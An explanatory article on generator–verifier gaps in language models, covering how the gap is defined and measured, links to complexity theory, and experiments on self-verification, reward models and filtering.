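# Generator–verifier gaps and whether recognizing a correct answer counts as knowing it

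## Producing an answer and recognizing one

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often recognize a correct answer that it could not have produced. Sometimes a model instead produces a correct answer and then rejects it when asked whether it is correct. Researchers call this mismatch a generator–verifier gap or a generation–verification gap. It matters in practice because developers can have a model produce many answers, keep those that pass a check and train the model on them. It also complicates claims about what a model knows, because people usually test knowledge by asking for an answer, and a model that fails such a test may still pick the right answer out of a list.

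Factoring is a simple example from arithmetic. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. To find them by trial division, one divides 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first twenty-two leave a remainder, and the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. The search could hardly have taken longer, because one only needs to try primes up to the square root of 8,051, which is just under 90, and only 89 was left. Someone given 83 and 97 can check that their product is 8,051 with a single multiplication, by subtracting 249 (3 × 83) from 8,300 (100 × 83).

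How hard it is to find the factors depends on the method, though. A person who notices that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100 can write it as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. For very large numbers, nobody knows a shortcut that works in general on an ordinary computer, and much of the internet's security relies on that. RSA encryption uses keys made by multiplying two large secret primes, and working backward from the product is exceptionally hard, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI, Claude, and idle graphics processors to factor a 270-digit number of this type. The record came from coordinating computing capacity, not from a new algorithm, and anyone with the two factors can confirm it instantly. The much longer RSA-2048 is still out of reach of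 ordinary computers, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In late November rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor, but the Anthropic paper at the centre of them does not break RSA, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.

A person who cannot recall an actor's name may still recognize it when a friend reads out a list. Psychologists have long studied this difference between recall and recognition. The case resembles factoring, but the check works differently. Multiplication proves that 83 and 97 are the right factors, even to someone who has never seen their product before. The letters of a name do not prove that it belongs to the actor, so a person who recognizes it relies on something already in memory.

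In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) separate factual gaps from computational ones in roughly this way. They add a class of aesthetic gaps, such as that of a reader who can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but could never write it.

### One model in two roles

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. One run of the network over its input is a forward pass. A program then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the network yields a token that marks the end. This drawing is what researchers mean by sampling an answer, and a model that produces an answer in this way acts as a generator. If $x$ is the question and the answer $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the chance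 of getting exactly that answer is a product with one factor for each token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Small chances of error build up over the course of an answer. If only one wording is acceptable, it is ten tokens long, and the right token has a 90 percent chance at each step, the whole answer comes out right about 35 percent of the time.

Sampling temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities used to draw each token. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is now the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1, they have about 94 and 6 percent at 0.5, and about 67 and 33 percent at 2. Near zero, the program takes the most likely token every time, so asking again brings the same answer. Getting a hundred different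 attempts at a problem requires a higher temperature.

A model acts as a verifier when it is given a question and a proposed answer and asked to judge the answer. The judgment can be a yes or no, a score such as the probability the model assigns to the token "yes", or a ranking of several proposed answers. The verifier can be the model that produced the answer, which is called self-verification, or a different one. It also need not be a language model. A program that multiplies 83 by 97 can check a proposed answer to that problem, and Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, lets a computer check every step of a proof.

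"What is the capital of France?" is a question for a generator, and "Is Paris the capital of France?" is one for a verifier. The verifier chooses between two tokens, while the generator chooses a series of tokens from the model's whole vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues consider this difference a plausible partial explanation for why models judge facts better than they produce them. It also makes the two abilities hard to compare fairly. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a blind guess at a basketball score is almost never right, so any measure of the gap has to allow for luck. The wrong answers shown to the verifier also matter, because a model will reject "banana" as the capital of France more readily than "London".

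Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4, then one of OpenAI's flagship models, on several subjects, including basketball scores. For games from around 2013, the model gave the right final score half the time. When the question contained the right score, the model accepted it 80 percent of the time, and it rejected altered scores 88 percent of the time. They illustrate the difference with two people who disagree about a game. If the two ask the model for the score, they get the right one half the time. If each submits a score for checking, the model accepts only the right one in about 70 percent of cases and only the wrong one in about 2 percent. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so the disagreement is not resolved.

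The gap was even wider when the same researchers trained smaller models on invented facts. At one stage of training, the models judged the facts with accuracy well above chance but could produce almost none of them.

A forward pass uses a fixed amount of computation for a text of a given length, however hard the question is. A model can get around this limit by thinking, which here means writing text for itself before it answers. Each token of thinking adds another forward pass, and later passes can use the intermediate results in the text. A model asked to factor 8,051 can then try the primes one after another, as a person would on paper, instead of having to produce the factors more or less at once.

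Producing and recognizing an answer begin to overlap when the verifier can think too. A model looking for factors may propose 83 in its thinking, multiply to check it, and keep the result. A model judging someone else's answer may solve the whole problem itself and compare. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around a similar overlap in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. Several small models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, so each in effect judges the others' work while writing its own. A claim that a model recognizes more than it produces therefore means little unless we know how much thinking the model did in each role. The amount of thinking seems to matter less for stored facts. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often the models produced the right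 value, presumably because a model that cannot retrieve the score of a game cannot work it out step by step.

### Is checking always easier than finding?

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes the intuition behind the factoring example precise. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 85?", the evidence is 83. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem in polynomial time does not need the evidence. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question,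 known as the P versus NP problem.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody knows how to find such a list significantly faster than by trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Tens of thousands of other problems, such as colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ, are equivalent to this one in the sense that a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all.

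Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists and that P ≠ NP, though their reasons fall well short of a proof. Gasarch lists these reasons in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast method and failed, and a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for all the others, which seems too much to hope for. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof does not supply a technique that could settle the original question.

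A bolder conjecture of the same kind concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions, and each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition. Checking a given choice is easy, but with $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices to try, more than 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. If the hypothesis is true, better methods can reduce the exponent by at most a constant factor.

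In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI, that the hypothesis is false. The exponent in its algorithm grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, so 3-SAT does not need exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a second refutation, which one of the company's internal models discovered. P versus NP is still open because the new running time is far above polynomial. The algorithm also does not carry over to NP problems in general. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities.

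The refutation changed nothing about solving 3-SAT in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the refutation's parameters that even the faster version of the algorithm tries all the possibilities on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Engineers had already been solving large formulas of this kind for years with programs that have no good worst-case guarantee.

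The theorems correspond only loosely to practice, which is the main reason not to treat "checking is easier than finding" as a law about language models. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems generating a solution is provably harder than checking one. This goes too far for the NP problems they have in mind, because such a proof would establish P ≠ NP, which remains unproven. Even a proof would cover only the worst cases of a problem as its size grows without limit. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could hold while neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". For example, if P = NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, but AI models now find proofs of important theorems without any such result. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that as recently as 2022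 he had not foreseen this.

The theory also assumes a checker that never errs. A language model acting as verifier may accept a wrong product or reject a correct one, so it can be worse at checking answers than at producing them. Many questions also lack evidence that is quick to check. Adding up the distances confirms that a tour through fifty cities is under 5,000 kilometres long, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no shorter tour exists. An old basketball score also contains no evidence that it is correct, so a model without access to records can only compare it with what it retained from training.

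In everyday speech, people are inconsistent about what they call knowledge in such cases. A person with an actor's name on the tip of the tongue will say "I know this", and few listeners object. Yet nobody would say that a person knows the factors of 8,051 merely because they could find them with a pencil by trying twenty-three primes. Both situations occur in language models, often in the same system, and they raise two questions. The first is how far models can recognize answers that they cannot produce, which experiments can settle, at least for a given model and task. The second is whether a model knows an answer if it can only recognize it, or can reach it only by producing many candidates and checking them. This question is partly philosophical, because accounts of knowledge differ over what a knower must be able to do.

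## How the gap is defined and measured

Several different quantities are called the generation–verification gap, and the same two models can have a wide gap by one measure and a negative one by another. To tell them apart, suppose a generator has a 20 percent chance of answering any question correctly. The verifier accepts 80 percent of the correct answers (its true positive rate) and 30 percent of the wrong ones (its false positive rate). Out of 100 answers, it accepts 16 of the 20 correct ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. So 16 of the 40 accepted answers are correct, which gives the verifier a precision of 40 percent, twice the generator's accuracy.

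### The gain from filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as a gain of this kind. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, it is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of the generator's answers, which is the same as accuracy if a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The verifier gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and the function $w$ turns the score into a weight. $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the generator after reweighting, which multiplies the probability of each answer by its weight and rescales the results to add up to one. If accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected ones get 0, reweighting discards the rejected answers. Other weights only make high-scoring answers more common. In the example, accuracy goes from 20 to 40 percent, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

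A generator that is already right 90 percent of the time cannot gain 20 points. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question $x$ by the room left for improvement and then averages over the questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}\right]$$

In the example there are 80 points of room for improvement, so the relative gap is 25 percent. If the same verifier judges the stronger generator, it accepts 72 of the 90 correct answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 96 percent. The gap shrinks to 6 points because there are fewer errors to remove, even though the verifier is as good as before. The relative gap grows to 60 percent.

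The relative gap can have a different sign from the gap because it is an average of ratios. Suppose that filtering raises accuracy on one question from 20 to 40 percent and lowers it on another from 90 to 80 percent. The average gap is plus 5 points, but the relative gaps are plus 25 and minus 100 percent, which average to minus 37.5. This also happened when Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 7B score its own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 1 to 10. With a cutoff of 9, the gap was plus 0.70 points and the relative gap was minus 0.35 percent.

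In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a verification gain that is nearly the same quantity as the gap. They draw 64 answers to each problem, compute the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts, and subtract the share among all 64. If the verifier rejects every answer to a problem, they use the generator's unfiltered accuracy. Some rule for this case is necessary, and the choice matters when attempts are few. In the example, a user with one attempt who counts a rejection as a failure is right only 16 percent of the time, less often than without the verifier.

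In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use a shortcut called verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy and requires only one round of verdicts. To test it, they paired each of 12 models as generator with each of the 12 as verifier, and let the generator retry until the verifier accepted an answer, for up to ten attempts. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

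Their formula computes precision over a whole dataset, though, which can overstate how well a verifier works. Suppose a generator gets an easy question right 90 percent of the time and a hard one right 10 percent of the time. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one has a precision of 90 percent, compared with the generator's accuracy of 50 percent, even though it hasn't distinguished right answers from wrong ones on either question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a mild form of this effect on software-repair tasks. It measured the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one, a kind of ranking test that can also be used to define what a model knows. That chance was 0.79 when the solutions could come from different tasks and 0.75 when they came from the same task.

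### When filtering helps

Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy, $\tau$ the verifier's true positive rate and $\varphi$ its false positive rate, all for a single question. The verifier accepts a share $p\tau$ of all answers correctly and a share $(1-p)\varphi$ wrongly, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\tau}{p\tau + (1-p)\varphi}$$

Subtracting $p$ and putting everything over the same denominator gives

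$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(\tau - \varphi)}{p\tau + (1-p)\varphi}$$

If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts at least some answers, every factor except $\tau - \varphi$ is positive, so the gap is positive exactly when the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. A verifier that accepts answers at random, or accepts all of them, accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so the gap is zero.

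Statisticians call the difference $\tau - \varphi$ Youden's J, which is unrelated to the $J$ above. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It contains the same information as Youden's J, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy*. It equals $(1 + \tau - \varphi)/2$, so guessing scores 50 percent. The verifier in the example has a balanced accuracy of 75 percent with either generator, but its precision is 40 percent with one and 96 percent with the other.

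The size of the gap depends on a ratio. In terms of odds, the formula for precision becomes

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau}{\varphi}$$

When the verifier in the example accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct rise by a factor of 80/30, or 8/3. They go from 1:4 to 2:3 for the weak generator and from 9:1 to 24:1 for the strong one. If only one answer in a thousand is correct, about 0.3 percent of the answers the verifier accepts will be correct, so searches for very rare answers need far stricter verifiers.

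A verifier with higher balanced accuracy can therefore be the worse filter. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for rule violations in a sample where 8.3 percent of the items are violations. The first catches 76 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 15 percent of the other items, while the second catches 57 percent and wrongly flags 8 percent. The first scores higher on balanced accuracy, the metric Collot and colleagues recommend for comparing how often different models break the rules. But the second is better for someone who wants to keep only real violations, because its precision is 41 percent, compared with 32 percent for the first. That is a gain of 33 points over the 8.3 percent base rate, instead of 24.

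$\tau$ and $\varphi$ depend on the generator as well as the verifier, although the formulas treat them as fixed properties of the verifier. When Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B check mathematics solutions, it rejected 68 percent of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17 percent of the wrong ones by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32 to 83 percent. If the true positive rate were 95 percent in both cases, the gap for a generator that is right 90 percent of the time would be about 6 points at the lower false positive rate and about 1 point at the higher. It is therefore risky to use a verifier's error rates on one model's answers to predict how well it will filter another's.

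### Other quantities with the same name

Many comparisons take how often a model judges answers correctly and subtract how often it produces correct ones. Davidson and colleagues define such a difference for a model that judges its own answers. In the example, the verifier accepts 16 correct answers from the weak generator and rejects 56 wrong ones, so 72 percent of its verdicts are right, 52 points more than the generator's accuracy. With the strong generator, 79 percent of its verdicts are right, 11 points less than the generator's accuracy. The gap is then negative, although filtering still removes most of the errors. With the weak generator, a verifier that rejected everything would be right 80 percent of the time, a lead of 60 points, but would leave the user with no answers.

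Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, give the name to something close to the opposite of a gain. Their starting point is pass@k, also called coverage, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a question that a generator gets right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

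so a generator that is right 20 percent of the time has a pass@10 of 89 percent. Their gap is pass@k minus the share of questions on which the verifier actually picks a correct answer. A wide gap here is a sign of bad verification, because correct answers are there and the verifier fails to find them. A perfect verifier closes this gap completely, while by the definition of Song and colleagues it produces the widest gap possible.

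Extra attempts do not solve the problem. Iyengar shows that if a user draws $k$ answers and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts, the chance of success is the verifier's precision times the chance that it accepts at least one answer. In the example, this is 31 percent with three attempts and just under 40 percent with ten. It can never exceed the precision of 40 percent, even though pass@k keeps rising towards 100 percent.

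| Quantity | Used by | Generator right 20% of the time | Generator right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from filtering | Song and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | 20 points | 6 points |
| Relative gap | Song and colleagues | 25% | 60% |
| Accuracy of verdicts minus accuracy of answers | Davidson and colleagues | 52 points | −11 points |
| Pass@10 minus success rate | Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 50 points | 4 points |

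Pass@k also needs care, because calculating it from a model's average success rate overstates it when questions differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27 percent of its attempts at problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, its pass@10 would be 96 percent. Iyengar calculated pass@10 from the model's success rate on each problem and got 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

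### Errors in measuring the gap

To allow for lucky guesses in yes-or-no verdicts, Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy a verifier could get by always giving the more common verdict. If a share $\alpha$ of the proposed answers is wrong, this baseline is the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For example, when nine in ten proposed answers are correct, a verifier has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to count as useful.

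The correction can change which ability appears stronger. In the test on basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, 34 points above its generation accuracy of 50 percent. The correction lowers the verification score to 34, which puts it behind generation. This comparison unfairly favors generation, because even a perfect verifier scores only 50 after the correction. Doubling the corrected score gives $\tau - \varphi$, which runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfection, much as generation accuracy does. On that scale, verification leads by 68 to 50.

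Some of Davidson and colleagues' tables omit the correction. Averaged over share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, the smallest GPT 5.4 model had a generation accuracy of 0.00 and a verification accuracy of 0.39. The listed gap of 0.39 was the widest of the three model sizes at low reasoning effort, even though the model verified less accurately than a coin toss would. It accepted 49 percent of the true statements and 71 percent of the altered ones, so filtering answers by its verdicts would make them worse. Refusals also distort the comparison, because the model often declined to produce an answer, which counted as a failure, but never declined to judge one.

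A verifier that accepts nearly everything scores well if it is tested only on correct answers. At medium rather than low reasoning effort, the medium-sized GPT 5.4 model accepted more true statements (91 percent, up from 71) but rejected fewer altered ones (43 percent, down from 54). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, rose by only about 4 points. Numerical ratings can also be biased toward approval. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model whose scores they plotted.

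The choice of wrong answers can also inflate the gap. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were significantly worse at rejecting songs that had held that place in a neighbouring week than at rejecting random songs from the top ten. Wrong answers that a generator produces may be even harder to reject, since a model assigned them a relatively high probability.

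There is good reason to measure the gap before any training, because a gain after training can come from better formatting rather than better verification. When Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, two models improved by more than the measured gap could explain. They had mainly learned to put the answer where the grading program looked for it. Before training, a lenient program that searched the whole text found more correct answers than a strict one, but after one round of training the difference was gone. Format can also affect measurements made before training. One of the prompts in the study told the verifier to reject any solution without the phrase "The answer is", whatever its content.

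### Ways to obtain a verdict

The quickest way is to read a verdict from the model's probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed models a proposed answer and recorded the probability of the reply "True". Song and colleagues use the words "Correct" and "Incorrect" and compute

$$\hat{u}(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{Correct})}{P(\text{Correct}) + P(\text{Incorrect})}$$

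where both probabilities are for the next token after the question, the answer and a request for judgment. This takes one forward pass and leaves no room for thinking. The result is a number between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a cutoff, and the choice can decide whether there is a gap at all. With Llama-3.1 8B on GSM8K, keeping a fixed share of the best-scoring answers to each question gave a gap of plus 4.68 points. A single cutoff of 0.7 for all questions gave minus 2.25, from the same scores.

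A verifier can also write out its reasoning before answering yes or no or giving a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues limited this reasoning to about 50 words. Writing it takes many forward passes, and the verdict can vary between runs, although it rarely did for the larger models. On GSM8K, the written verdicts gave a positive gap for all the medium-sized and large models, while verdicts based on probabilities sometimes made results worse. Davidson and colleagues guard against a bias toward yes by asking once whether the answer is correct and once whether it is incorrect.

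In a tournament, the verifier compares answers in pairs rather than judging each one alone. The winners meet in the next round, and after five rounds one of 32 answers is left. If the verifier picks the correct answer in a share $q$ of the pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, a round raises accuracy from $p$ by $p(1-p)(2q-1)$, so it helps whenever $q$ is above one half. If $q$ stayed at 80 percent, five rounds would raise a generator's accuracy from 61 percent to about 99. The best result that Song and colleagues got from five rounds on GSM8K was a gain of only 7.8 points from 61 percent. They found that each round generally helped less than the one before, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the verifier wrongly prefers. If all 32 answers to a question are wrong, the tournament still selects one of them.

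Song and colleagues found generally low correlations between these methods' scores, even though the same model scored the same answers. When used to filter answers, written verdicts slightly improved accuracy on most questions, while verdicts from probabilities pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0 or 100 percent.

Combining verifiers can help when they often disagree. If two verifiers like the one in the example made their errors independently, both would accept 64 percent of the correct answers but only 9 percent of the wrong ones, and precision would rise from 40 to 64 percent. Song and colleagues tried this by keeping only answers that passed every filter. For Qwen-2 7B, the separate gaps were 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points, and the combined gap was 5.5. Most combinations helped, but the gains were small, which suggests that much of the disagreement was noise. One bad filter can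 also outweigh the benefit of useful ones. For Qwen-1.5 14B, filtering by verdicts from probabilities lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, and adding two useful filters still left it 5.6 points down.

Taking a majority vote among several judges has a similar limit. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the precision attainable with many attempts if it multiplies the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. If a vote raised the true positive rate in the example from 80 to 90 percent and the false positive rate from 30 to 36 percent, precision would fall from 40 to about 38 percent. Voting had this effect with real judges on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

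## Whether checking and producing can come apart completely

It is easy to build a verifier that cannot produce answers. For example, a program that multiplies two numbers can check the factors of 8,051 but cannot find them. A language model is a harder case, because the same network produces both the answers and the verdicts. Checking and producing seem least likely to separate when the verdict comes from the model's own probability of writing the answer, because such a model presumably cannot rate an answer highly without also becoming likely to write it.

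### Ranking answers without producing them

A reward model gives each answer a number for its quality, which developers use to train other models or to choose among their answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two ways of getting this number from a language model. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that turns the network's internal state, after it has read the question and the answer, into a score. An implicit reward model needs no extra layer. Its score depends on how the probability of the answer under the model, $\pi$, compares with the probability under a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before training:

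$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The positive constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the reward. The reward is zero if training left the probability of the answer unchanged and positive if training raised it. Every language model defines such a reward relative to a chosen reference. Training uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and adjusts the model until the better one has the higher reward.

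Implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately than explicit ones. One proposed explanation was that they have to learn to produce correct answers as well as to recognize them. Razin and colleagues prove that they do not have to. They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer to a question at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong one. Their first theorem states that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even if, for every question,

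$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of correct answers. In words, the chance of producing a correct answer has grown by at most a constant factor.

The proof constructs a model with this property by multiplying only the correct answers' probabilities under the reference model by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then dividing all probabilities by the new total $Z$ so that they add up to one. Every correct answer then has a reward of $\delta - \beta \ln Z$ and every wrong one has $-\beta \ln Z$, so the difference is exactly $\delta$. Since $Z$ is greater than one, dividing by it lowers every probability, so no correct answer's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

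Suppose the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts and the factor is 1,000. The new model finds one about once in a billion attempts, which is useless in practice, yet it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. This is possible because ranking depends on how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the reference, while producing a correct answer in practice requires a high absolute probability. The construction uses the same reweighting that Song and colleagues use to define the generation–verification gap, with a perfect verifier whose weights for correct and wrong answers differ by a fixed factor.

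A model that writes from left to right does not need to work out how a correct answer will continue before it starts writing. When correct answers are this rare, the constructed model gives the early tokens almost the same probabilities as the reference does. Most of the change in probabilities comes late, when the text so far shows whether the answer is likely to be right.

The factor does not grow with the difficulty of the question, but it can be large. Razin and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 0.01, and a margin of 0.1 then allows a factor of about 22,000. The factor can also be arbitrarily close to one, because ranking requires only some positive margin. Even a fixed factor of 22,000 makes little difference on a task where the chance of success falls exponentially as the questions get longer, because the multiplied chance still falls exponentially.

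The theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it can, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are tours that follow a graph's edges, visit every vertex exactly once and return to the start. Finding one belongs to the same class of hard problems as 3-SAT, while checking one only requires looking up each edge. They generated ten-vertex graphs, each built around a hidden tour so that at least one existed. For each graph, they paired a correct tour with an ordering of the vertices that was not a tour. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, on 1,000 such pairs. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward ranked the correct tour higher 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit reward. When the same model had to write a tour for each training and test graph, it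 never wrote a correct one.

This is about as complete a separation as an experiment could show, but both halves of the result have limits. The model had one attempt per graph, or 3,600 attempts over three training runs. A random ordering of ten vertices matches a given tour once in 181,440 attempts, so a model several times better than chance at finding tours would probably still have failed every time. The ranking may also have been easier than it sounds. The graphs contained on average about 17 of the 45 possible edges, so about six of the ten steps in a randomly chosen wrong ordering would follow edges the graph lacked. A model could reject such an ordering without checking every step. If it ranked 0.7 percent of all wrong tours above the right one, a search through every possible tour would find more than a thousand wrong ones with higher scores.

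Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their sensitivity to wording. These rewards are based on the probability of writing an answer, so they can depend heavily on which words it contains. In another experiment, the team trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. The implicit rewards ranked every pair of original answers correctly, but only about 2 percent of pairs when the same views were expressed in other words. The explicit rewards made no errors on either set.

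### Producing without judging

When a question has a single short answer, a model that usually gets it right also has a way to check proposed answers. If the model is right more than half the time, the right answer is the one it gives most often. Anyone can therefore check a proposed answer by asking the model the question several times and comparing the proposal with its most common response. The model could do the same by solving the problem again before giving a verdict. If its verdicts are still poor, it isn't using information it has. This method doesn't work for a summary or a line of dialogue, because a good one can differ from anything the model would write.

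The best-known evidence that models produce better than they judge comes from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. In one version of each task, the model or person wrote a response and crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model or person picked the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model wrote better responses than people but picked the correct response less often. Both did so on 7.

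The paradox compares models with people. West and colleagues predict that a model will understand less than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model is more accurate at picking responses than at writing them. They also had models write texts and answer questions about them. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. People answered such questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would do at least as well on their own texts. In a parallel test with pictures, one system drew the images and others judged them, so that test did not measure self-verification.

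### Whether the questions were simply harder

A model may look bad at judging because the wrong options are unusually tempting, so West and colleagues varied how tempting they were. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong summaries were far off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate with both kinds. The difficulty of the options therefore explains much of why the models scored low, but not why they scored lower than people. The standards for writing and choosing also differed, since many different written responses could satisfy the crowd workers, while only one option on the list counted as correct.

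Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, removed that difference. They had a model write several answers to each question and scored one chosen at random. Then they showed the model all its answers, asked it to pick the best, and scored its pick the same way. The second score minus the first is the gain from filtering. They tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and instruction following. In 54 of 56 comparisons, they found no statistically significant gain.

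| Model and task | Random answer correct | Picked answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, trivia | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, trivia | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat, mathematics | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, trivia | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo, mathematics | 93.6% | 94.3% |

The second and fourth rows show the two significant gains. Trivia scores fell by 1 point on average, but only because of LLaMA-2 7B. The other 13 models gained an average of 0.2 points. The lack of a significant result is weak evidence that there is no gain. The strongest models gained a little on nearly every task, and GPT-4-turbo could have gained at most 6.4 points on mathematics. If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, picking among them cannot change the score, however well the model judges them.

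Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty more directly by making the wrong answers easier to rule out. They replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided the wrong answers to the mathematics problems by 100. The models were then much better at picking correct trivia answers than at producing them, and every model's results on mathematics improved. So the models could judge answers, but could not reliably tell their own mistakes from their correct answers.

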